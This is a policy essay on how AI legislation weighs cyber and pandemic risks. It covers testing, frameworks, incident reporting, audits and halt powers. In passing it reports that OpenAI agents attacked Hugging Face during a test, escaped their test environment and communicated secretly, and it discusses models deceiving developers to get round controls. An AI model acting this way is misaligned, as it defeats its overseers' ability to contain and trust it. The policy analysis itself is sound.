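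A large cyberattack is the obvious scenario for a first trial of insurance pricing. Narayanan and Kapoor complain in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* that security specialists, unlike those who study pandemics or finance, don't usually model catastrophic losses. They think Amodei's warning about agents taking over the internet deserves study, and note that Lloyd's, the insurance market, has said cyber losses could far exceed what insurers can absorb. Underwriters could begin with claims from smaller attacks, and several insurers could price the same scenario separately. If their figures differed by a factor of 100, there would be little point in asking them to price an engineered epidemic.

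## The costs of building policy on worst cases

Even if insurers could agree on a price for covering an engineered epidemic, a law written with that disaster in mind might do more harm than good. It could draw attention away from more common dangers, cost more than the risk justifies, write an early misjudgement into law, shelter the largest companies from competition, or use up money that would save more lives elsewhere. These objections hold even if the probability estimates are sound, and most of them also apply to some laws against cyberattacks.

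### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other dangers

The news that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face drew only a few headlines in the summer of 2026. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 170 million views about a week later, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*, and CNN, CBS and Fox News interviewed him. In an October essay in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say the contrast is easy to explain. They argue that hacks are in the news every day and this one did no known harm to ordinary people, whereas everyone can imagine extinction.

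Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press (*Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety*, 2026) that talk of existential risk was diverting attention from present dangers, such as military AI systems that already help to kill people. She added that Silicon Valley is more comfortable discussing existential risk than surveillance or the hacking incidents.

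Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this causal claim on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in one newspaper's style so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the last two of the three experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

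The catastrophic headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. This effect did not appear in the third and largest experiment. Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

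These experiments ran in 2024 and measured the opinions of people who had read a few headlines. They don't show how months of coverage affect a legislature's timetable or an agency's budget. The evidence on that is thinner and mixed. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Zvi quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that the importance voters attached to AI rose as much in the week after Coxon's post as in the whole year before. Zvi also describes previously hard-to-reach lawmakers rushing to meetings about AI, prompted by both the Hugging Face attack and the resignation. On this account, the extinction warning drew some of the attention to the hack that it had not received earlier.

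But attention did not always bring in the right people. Lee (2026), in *Secure What Is Already Here*, complains that when Senator Sanders convened senators that month to hear about the dangers of AI, none of the three experts had made a career in cybersecurity, forensics or incident response. One had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, so the senators did hear about cybersecurity, but only from researchers who specialise in AI risk.

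An engineered pandemic doesn't fit neatly on either side of this dispute. The two sceptics writing in Breakthrough Journal think fear of extinction has diverted time and attention from plausible catastrophes, including biological weapons. A cyber scenario can also divert attention from other dangers, as the alarm over Mythos did in Washington in the spring of 2026. Even within cybersecurity, the prospect of agents seizing the internet gets more attention than fraud, which makes up 85 per cent of the losses the FBI counts.

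The objection to building policy on worst cases applies to any rule that bases its priorities on the most dramatic scenario. It gives legislators a reason to write ordinary harms into the law and to consult people who investigate computer break-ins. It is not a reason to reject a duty to test models, because testers can look for ordinary harms as well as catastrophic ones.

### Fear and the neglect of probability

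Sunstein called a different danger "probability neglect" in a 2002 article of that name. When an outcome arouses strong feelings, people think about how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is. He cites an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid various risks. The median answer was $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. For a painful electric shock, the median answers were $7 and $10, so people would pay only about 43 per cent more to avoid a shock that was 99 times as likely. A legislature that answers to frightened voters may likewise spend almost as much on a remote danger as on a probable one.

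The United States may have done this after the attacks of September 2001. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart estimated that the country was spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before. They assumed, generously in their view, that the extra measures cut the risk of a successful attack by 45 percentage points. If a typical attack would do $100 million of damage, the spending broke even only if terrorists would otherwise have carried out this many attacks:

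- $75 billion ÷ (0.45 × $100 million) = about 1,667 a year, or more than four a day.

Nothing in the record suggested such numbers. From 1970 to 2007, including the September 11 attacks, an American's yearly chance of dying in a terrorist attack was about 1 in 3.5 million.

Defenders of the spending could say that it was meant to prevent the worst attacks, not the typical ones. The same formula shows how much the result depends on which attacks are counted. The average epidemic in Righetti's model would cost about $22 trillion. Measures that cost $75 billion a year and removed 45 per cent of the risk would break even if the yearly chance of such an epidemic were otherwise about 0.76 per cent (once in 130 years). Righetti estimates that future AI would add 0.85 percentage points to the yearly chance, so on his figures even a counterterrorism-sized budget would narrowly pay for itself.

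That calculation is not an argument for spending $75 billion, because nobody has shown that rules on AI developers could remove nearly half of the added risk, and the 0.85 points are the least reliable part of the estimate. The comparison with counterterrorism shows that planning for worst cases can become wasteful when officials never ask how many attacks a measure would have to prevent to justify its cost. Mueller and Stewart's question is worth asking about every AI bill, and expensive bills are the least likely to prevent enough harm to justify their cost.

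It's less clear that the public is ignoring probability in the case of AI. Hoes and Gilardi's participants judged catastrophe less likely than present harms, so they were not ignoring probability altogether. Opinion may have changed since. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, observes that the views of the risk that reached the public included some of the most extreme, and calls fear "the simplest story". In Shor's September polling, 64 per cent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. But voters can believe this without believing that AI will probably destroy humanity.

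Cyber policy also has vivid worst cases, such as AI agents taking over the internet. Lee wants investigators to estimate the cost of that scenario before senators legislate against it. In 2016 a network of hijacked cameras and video recorders made Twitter, Reddit and Netflix unreachable for most of a day, and the attacker paid nothing for the machines. AI agents need far more computing power. If they run on a commercial model, the provider can see the usage and shut it off, and if attackers run the model themselves, they have to pay for chips and electricity. Lee found no published figure for what the Hugging Face attack cost to run, but METR and its partner spent roughly $400,000 on AI usage in six days to reconstruct it, and OpenAI's clean-up used computing time worth between $4 million and $15 million.

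Lee's point about cost is a useful check on the scenario but doesn't refute it. OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so they never had to pay for anything, and criminals who broke into a data centre might not either. Still, an estimate of how much computing power an attack on the whole internet would need could make the scenario more or less credible within months.

Lawmakers may make the opposite mistake with everyday cybercrime. Narayanan and Kapoor describe harms so gradual that people get used to them, such as the decline of journalism. Fraud that takes a few hundred dollars from each of many victims is probably another such harm, and a legislature guided by public alarm will do too little about it.

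### Rules that come too early

In April 2024 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made a clear case that early rules lock in mistakes. Its paper *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* recalls that in 2023 experts warned that chatbots would make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy". Legislators proposed a new federal agency to oversee AI developers, and some experts wanted to ban open-source language models. RAND's trial then found no significant difference between teams with and without a model, and an OpenAI study found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift. A congressional commission reached a similar view. ITIF concluded that the early proposals would have stifled innovation without making anyone safer, and that policymakers should strengthen existing biosecurity rules, which apply whatever technology an attacker uses.

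ITIF was right about the models of 2023, and its case against a ban on open-source models has held up well. A ban would have deprived researchers and defenders of useful tools for years over a danger those tools did not pose. But ITIF wrongly described expert opinion as settled. Within a year of the article, AI was outscoring most virologists on a written test, and Anthropic later tightened its safeguards. The 2025 laboratory trial, however, found no reliable advantage for beginners, which is closer to what ITIF expected. Opinion has therefore changed direction at least twice in three years, and a law based on either the fear of 2023 or the reassurance of early 2024 would soon have been a poor fit.

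Numerical thresholds in statutes also go out of date. California's law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Sacks puts the leading models at roughly 10<sup>27</sup>, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If he is right, California's threshold is already about a tenth of what the leading models use. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more models that are no longer unusual, unless someone has the authority to change it.

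Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that existing laws, with modifications, are enough. He cites the agreement of two people who rarely agree, President Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Khan supports his argument less than he suggests. She wrote that prosecutors can already charge companies that release dangerous products, but also that officials should pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws. Existing law also works mainly by punishing harm after it happens, which is little use against an irreversible disaster.

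A better reply to the charge that regulation is premature is that some rules are meant to show whether stricter ones are needed. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes reducing uncertainty as perhaps the chief task of frontier AI regulation for now, and notes that such rules would apply to only five to ten US firms. If a testing requirement had passed in 2023, the government would have directly received both the reassuring results about that year's models and the worrying results about later ones.

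The other reply is that a legislature that waits may legislate in a panic. PJ Media's *AI Executives Believe a Serious 'Incident' Is 'Inevitable'* (2026), citing Axios, reports that many AI industry insiders expect a major incident within six to twelve months and want to shape the laws that would follow. They think the most likely incident is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access or even power and water. Danny Sawyer of Google signed the July letter on pacing AI development even though he thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, because he considers a planned approach better than a panicked one (The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). The Commerce Department's 90-minute ultimatum to Anthropic in June suggests what a panicked response might look like. Congress may soon have a chance to plan, since Democrats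 take control in 2027 and some Republicans are sympathetic. However, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump resists anything that might hinder the industry.

Rules based on cyber harms can also come too early, or too late to fit the models they govern. OpenAI's best models were completing AISI's hardest simulated attack within months of a model first completing the easier one, so a rule tied to either test would soon have needed rewriting. Legislators would at least have known to rewrite it. A mistaken rule about biology could stay in force for decades without an event to expose it, so expiry dates and scheduled reviews are more important for rules of that kind.

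The objection that regulation is premature is therefore strong against bans and release restrictions that rest on a forecast, and it would have justified defeating the ban on open-source models proposed in 2023. It applies to a duty to test and report mainly as an argument about how to draft the rule.

### Rules that favour the largest companies

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing, give evaluators access like that of employees, and meet safety thresholds before advancing further. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. Sacks called the plan obvious regulatory capture, according to Ya Libnan's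 *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios story. He argued that big laboratories can absorb such fixed costs, but the many firms that build small custom models can't.

The arithmetic supports him when a rule applies to every company. If audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year, to use an invented figure, that would be less than 0.02% of revenue for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August. For a start-up with $20 million in revenue, it would be half.

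Amodei says in his defence that he wants rules to slow the leading companies and spare their challengers. In an August post, which The Code reproduces, he pointed out that California's SB 53 spares companies with revenue below $500 million. The law does require some basic disclosures from smaller developers of very large models, but its heavier duties start at that figure. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the hypothetical audit would cost 2 per cent of revenue, which is noticeable but not fatal.

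However, a draft federal bill that Sacks attributes to Anthropic would have set the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's. In an October post, he warned that it would eventually catch most of Silicon Valley, but said some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). On that point at least, both sides accept a threshold but disagree about where to set it.

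Narrowing the rule to protect start-ups also leaves attackers more unregulated models to choose from. Advocates of AI safety worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. Legislators probably cannot write a rule that barely affects competition and still covers most of the models an attacker might use.

In September, Sacks also told Amodei and Altman that their companies are at the frontier, so they could slow down without anyone's permission, and that they should stop asking for an antitrust exemption to "form a cartel" (Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026)). Anthropic has partly taken up the challenge by delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei's reply to the rest is that only a law can bind every company.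 That is true, but a law that limits how fast competitors may improve their products would need more scrutiny than one that requires them to test for safety.

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) favors liability over audits, because damages rise with the harm a product does, while audits cost a small company as much as a large one. It points out that Amodei's September essay did not mention product liability. His November essay does, and opposes any weakening of it, as the long quotations in Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* show. The charge of regulatory capture fits OpenAI's support for the Illinois liability shield better than it fits Amodei's plan. Liability also does little to deter a company that a catastrophe would bankrupt.

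The column cites as a precedent the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed routes, controlled fares, and in 40 years never approved a new major airline. After Congress abolished the board, airlines competed freely while a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), continued to certify aircraft safety. This history is a much stronger argument against letting a regulator decide who may enter the market than against safety tests. But safety regulators also fail. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people.

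That failure is closer to a concern about who does the checking under Amodei's plan, which Sacks shares with some advocates of regulation. Sacks says METR, an obvious candidate to supply evaluators, has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Zvi, who supports strict regulation, fears that companies will write risk reports to satisfy the law and use a different document for their real decisions, as he says Anthropic has already done in California. A government could reduce the problem Sacks raises by choosing and paying the evaluators itself.

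Legislators learn more from asking whom a particular clause would burden than from arguing about motives, because AI money is on both sides. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, founded a political fund with Andreessen and the investor Ben Horowitz to campaign against candidates who favour regulation (Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026)). In November, Brockman and Altman wrote a memo in favour of shared limits on the most capable systems. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders also promote the accusation that safety concerns are a paid campaign.

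#### Control over who may use the best models

Limits on access can concentrate power even if they cost small developers nothing. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricting Mythos gave a few companies and US agencies control over a technology that everyone will depend on. It describes how, when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, filters diverted risky questions and attempts at distillation (training a small model on a larger one's answers) to a weaker model. Users were notified of the diversion except in distillation cases. Researchers protested, and two days after the release Anthropic apologised and made the diversion visible in those cases too. A filter against distillation may keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but it also stops competitors from copying a product, and users can't easily tell which purpose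 it serves.

Governments can also misuse such controls. The export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its models on 12 June followed a public quarrel between the company and the government over the military use of Claude, so observers could not be sure whether safety was the only motive. Foreign customers also learned that Washington could cut them off at will. The Stimson Center thinks this may push them towards Chinese models.

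This objection is aimed at cyber policy, where it is strongest because defenders need the restricted models for their own work. It applies less to biology, where a smaller number of vetted researchers have a use for the most dangerous abilities. Even so, a company that decides which universities count as legitimate has a good deal of power over science. The objection defeats permanent, discretionary limits on access to general-purpose models, but the Stimson Center itself concedes that a temporary limit may have been right for Mythos.

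### Resilience instead of rules on models

The last objection is that the money and effort would do more good elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI amplifies existing dangers, and that governments should invest in withstanding those dangers instead of trying to fix them inside AI models. Vaccines and disease surveillance save lives whether an epidemic begins in a laboratory or a market, and repairing software quickly stops attackers from exploiting a flaw whether or not AI found it. The Stimson Center makes the same case for cybersecurity, and points out that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget while tightening control of AI models.

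This is a persuasive claim about priorities, but as an argument against regulating developers it assumes that one kind of effort displaces the other. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes the same objection to the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The proposed cut shows that the administration neglected cyber defence, but not that restricting models caused the neglect. Governments neglected pandemics for decades before anyone proposed to regulate AI. And because companies would pay for most of the testing, repealing a testing duty would free little money for vaccines.

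Officials' time and legislators' attention are scarcer, and preventing rare catastrophes does compete with addressing present-day harms for them. A law that required an agency to approve every model might occupy the few people in government who understand both AI and biology. This is a stronger argument against elaborate licensing schemes than against tests by outside specialists.

Prevention at the source is sometimes cheaper as well. Proper containment of experiments by a handful of developers would have prevented the Hugging Face attack at far lower cost than having every organisation on the internet try to harden itself against escaped AI agents.

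Restriction and resilience can increase each other's value. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 organisations run software with a newly discovered flaw. Each month a fixed share of those still exposed install the repair. The table counts the months during which organisations are exposed while attackers have a model capable of exploiting the flaw:

| Share that install the repair each month | Attackers have the model at once | Attackers get it four months later |
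|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5,000 organisation-months | About 2,050 |
| 50% | 2,000 organisation-months | 125 |

Faster repairs alone cut the exposure by 60 per cent, and a four-month delay alone cuts it by 59 per cent. Together they cut it by more than 97 per cent. Four months is about the low end of AISI's estimate of the delay that rules on the best closed models could achieve. If nobody speeds up repairs, many organisations are still vulnerable when the delay ends, which is the Stimson Center's main worry about relying on restrictions.

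A four-month delay helps less in biology, because a government can't build vaccine factories or a surveillance network in that time. It has to pay for them well before any model crosses a threshold. The resilience objection is therefore stronger against rules based on pandemic risk than against rules based on cyber risk. A government that could afford only one should choose vaccines and surveillance over restrictions on models, since natural epidemics alone would justify much of the expense. A testing duty costs little enough that a government could fund it alongside those defences and use the results to decide which to build first.

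## Which rules each case supports

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on catastrophes, while the only federal testing scheme covers hacking. A legislator who accepts only one of the two cases would want to keep some of these rules, rewrite others and drop a few.

### Testing before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking for a voluntary framework to test the most capable American models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished the framework on time, by early August. The tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, and the government asks companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. It discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and does not plan to publish the details, according to Semafor.

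Critics of the secrecy point out that nobody would accept secret tests for medicines or cars. Semafor's columnist replies that there is little to hide yet, because the science of testing models is young, and that the scheme mainly gives the government a head start on what is coming. A head start is a good reason for early access, but not for hiding the test methods. Officials could publish what they test for and how they judge the results without revealing the software flaws that models find.

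The cyber case supports this framework almost as it stands, since 30 days' notice gives defenders time to repair flaws. But the framework covers only the leading American products, so it misses the Chinese models that most ARTEX attackers used. The pandemic case supports compulsory testing, since the least careful developer has little reason to volunteer, but it gives no reason to keep a framework that doesn't cover biology.

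The two cases also justify different consequences for a bad result. AISI's 32-step simulated attack gives testers a clear trigger for hacking, but they have nothing comparable for biology. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) argues more broadly that a proposed federal framework relies on methods that do not yet exist for its severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports and outside audits. Until such methods exist, a pass mark for biology would be arbitrary. The pandemic case therefore supports compulsory tests that gather information and trigger precautions agreed in advance, as Panjabi proposes, more than it supports an automatic ban on release.

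### Staged and identity-checked access

A developer can release a model to a few vetted users first, or reserve some abilities for people whose identity it has checked. Anthropic has done both. The cyber case supports giving defenders a head start that ends once they have had time to fix their systems. AISI estimates that downloadable models catch up within four to seven months. After that, a restriction mostly inconveniences honest users.

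The restriction against pandemics has to last longer, because vaccines and disease surveillance take years to build, but it can be much narrower. Few people need the most dangerous biological abilities, so a developer can check those people and leave the rest of the model open to everyone. A legislator who rejected the pandemic case would keep the head start and give it an expiry date, while one who rejected the cyber case would keep only the checks on biologists.

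In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's two most advanced models in a way that suited neither case. Ten days after the president had asked companies to cooperate voluntarily, the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which limit what American firms may supply to foreigners. Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone and restored them 19 days later, on 1 July.

Citizenship is a poor guide to who poses either danger. Many cybercriminals work abroad, but so do many people who defend hospitals and banks against them, and a lone biological attacker could as easily be American. The department used export controls because it already had that power and Congress had given it none designed for this purpose.

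### Published safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's account of which dangers it looks for, which test results would make it add safeguards, and who decides. California's SB 53, according to AGORA's copy of the statute, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish one, follow it and review it every year. They must publish any important change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. With each new model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally.

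The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York also creates an office to run the law and write further rules, and charges the largest developers for its costs. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, adds outside audits. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and the framework and audit duties take effect a year after the rest of the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

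All three laws cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, use the same definition of catastrophic risk, and put their heaviest duties on companies above the $500 million line. They differ mainly in timing and enforcement:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
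| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First public summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

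New York originally set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but cut them to $1 million and $3 million before the law took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. At its August 2026 rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes. The embarrassment of a lawsuit by a state attorney general would hurt a company more than the fine.

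The penalties apply when a company breaks its own framework, so a company can't be penalized for crossing a threshold it never set. Anthropic's policy of early 2026 had a threshold for biological weapons but none for cyberattacks, and it still had none for cyberattacks in July. Anthropic had made a commitment about the danger with no recorded victims but not about the one with thousands. OpenAI's policy had thresholds for both. California could object to Anthropic's framework only by arguing that it was too thin to comply, since the law requires companies to explain how they identify dangerous capabilities but lets them choose their own thresholds.

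Congress could fix this by passing the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. It would give a new under secretary of commerce 180 days to set minimum requirements for every framework. The bill also widens the definition of catastrophic risk. The state laws cover expert help with biological and similar weapons, and the bill adds "cyber weapon", so it would cover a model that helps a human hacker. But it keeps the states' threshold for how much harm a single incident must do.

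The pandemic case supports these frameworks as written. Without it, they would mostly guard against a cyberattack on a scale that few or no criminals have achieved, and would not cover the many small crimes that cause most of the observed harm. A legislator concerned mainly with those crimes would have to change the definition to count losses that accumulate over a year.

### Incident reporting

Developers have to tell a state agency about any "critical safety incident". The three state laws list the same four kinds:

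- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke that, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Every developer above the computing threshold has this duty, but only those with revenue above $500 million face penalties for ignoring it. A company that gives its models away may earn too little to face penalties, even though its safeguards are among the easiest for an attacker to remove.

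Reporting works well for frequent harms because there are enough reports to show a trend. If companies reported 1,000 AI-aided break-ins a year, chance would typically move the total by about 30, so a rise of 20 per cent, or 200 reports, would stand out within a year. Existing cybercrime data can't show an increase of that size. Investigators could also compare the cases to see which safeguards had failed. The total would still depend on how many companies noticed and reported the break-ins.

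Almost every year would bring no reports of an engineered epidemic, whether the yearly chance of one is 0.15 per cent or 1.0 per cent. The first report would also come too late, because a developer would probably hear of the epidemic from the news before it suspected that its model was involved. A 72-hour reporting deadline would help investigators trace the culprit but would not prevent the first outbreak.

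The state laws therefore require incident reports mainly for the kind of event that reporting suits least. Even the Hugging Face attack may not have to be reported under them. It killed nobody and did minimal damage, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' secret communication counted as deceiving the company and the test had not been designed to provoke such behaviour.

The Frontier Act removes the requirement of death or injury for stolen weights and for loss of control. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the bill's four types of incident require no harm, and interprets loss of control to include any model that breaks out of its test environment. Under that interpretation, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack.

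For pandemics, the events worth reporting are attempts, such as requests for dangerous help from someone who has disguised their work, or accounts that return after a ban. None of the three state laws requires such reports, and Anthropic disclosed its five cases voluntarily. If every large developer reported confidentially to one agency, the agency might notice a person who had queried several developers' models. It would also receive the names of innocent scientists, so the duty to report should apply only where there is evidence of concealment or intent.

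Incident reporting is easy to justify even without the pandemic case, and it would work better with a lower reporting threshold. If the pandemic case were the only reason for it, it would be worth having mainly if it covered attempts.

### Outside audits

Without outside checks, California has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions to enforce SB 53, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The law protects employees who assess catastrophic risks from retaliation if they report a violation, but an employee still has to notice the problem and be willing to risk a career by reporting it.

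Illinois is the first state to require audits. From 2028, every large developer must hire an outside auditor each year and show the auditor its unredacted documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The company has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions. The auditor checks whether the company followed its framework and the law's other requirements, not whether the framework is any good.

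The Frontier Act would also require each developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess its safeguards at least every six months. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, likes that private specialists would compete for the work, while the department would set standards and step in only when a catastrophe is imminent.

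The verifier would decide whether the safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both, which in effect requires an expected-value calculation. A verifier assessing hacking risk could start from data on attempts and losses, but one assessing epidemic risk would have to choose a number from a very wide range of estimates and weigh it against medical benefits that are just as hard to estimate. Two honest verifiers could reach opposite verdicts on the same model, and a developer would have good reason to hire the more lenient one.

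The bill includes some protection against lenient verifiers. The department could revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, and congressional auditors would report each year on the verifiers' independence. Revocation is a weaker threat in biology than in cybersecurity, because a failure there might not become apparent for decades. A licensed verifier would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its own wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury.

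The pandemic case gives a stronger reason for audits than the cyber case does, because probably nobody outside a company would discover that it had switched off its biological filters. An Illinois-style audit can establish whether the filters are on without estimating any probability. A judgement on whether the safeguards are adequate should wait until there are tests to base it on. If the pandemic case failed, audits would still be useful, though less necessary.

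#### Whether the state rules last

The Frontier Act as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan published a revised summary on 19 November under which stricter state laws would survive. The revised bill text had not appeared by the end of the month.

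CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, wants a single national rulebook and estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. On the group's assumptions, about $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is little help in judging three statutes that bind a handful of developers.

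Whether Congress bars the states from adding duties matters most to people who argue from observed cyber harms. If it does, no state could make developers report cyber incidents smaller than those the federal law covers, though states could still regulate the banks, hospitals and other businesses that use AI. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but thinks divided government makes the rules' scope and timing uncertain.

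### Power to halt a model

The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which it defines as a "present or impending" one. The secretary would have to proceed in stages:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. It lasts up to 45 days.
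2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary has to justify the order there, and must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The secretary may then issue a final order, with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires new findings.
4. The company can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington.

Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. Because the courts could not hear an ordinary challenge to a provisional order, a company could lose up to 45 days of business before a judge looked at the case.

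The bill would also bar any official, including the president, from using any other legal route to restrict a model on the ground that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule might have prevented the export-control order of June 2026, or at least given Anthropic a hearing. But it would apply only if fear of an imminent catastrophe was a substantial reason for the order, and an administration could say that it was acting on ordinary national security grounds.

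Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems offered to outside customers and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill would apparently not cover the attack that prompted it.

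Ordinary cybercrime does not justify such a drastic power. Suppose AI adds $67.9 billion of cybercrime a year, as Anterola and colleagues estimate for a model like Mythos. A 45-day halt could then prevent at most $8.4 billion, even if every extra crime depended on the halted company's models. Anthropic's customers pay it about $8 billion in 45 days and presumably get more than $8 billion of value. Customers and criminals could both switch to another company, which would reduce both the cost and the benefit of a halt. Since one developer's models account for only part of the added crime, the halt would almost certainly cost more than it saved.

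A halt would be most useful against AI agents that attacked on their own while running on a company's computers, because the company could stop them and each hour of delay would matter. The cyber case therefore supports the power to order a halt, but that support comes from a modelled scenario rather than from the crimes that investigators have counted.

The pandemic case mainly supports halting a model before its release. After release, an order can stop new users from getting help, but it can't take back advice already given or delete downloaded copies. It is also hard for the secretary to know when a biological catastrophe is imminent, because a lone attacker's preparations would be hidden. The bill requires the secretary to apply the department's published methods, if any, before making a final finding. If warning signs were agreed in advance, the department could publish those.

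### Synthesis screening

Screening happens outside the AI industry, at companies that make DNA or RNA to order. Before filling an order, they check what it contains and who the customer is. In June 2026 Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and others signed a letter asking for laws to require this. According to Semafor, they warned that AI systems "outperform PhD-level virologists" on many questions and could help people make deadly pathogens. A sceptic could point out that such laws would mostly bind companies other than the signatories' own.

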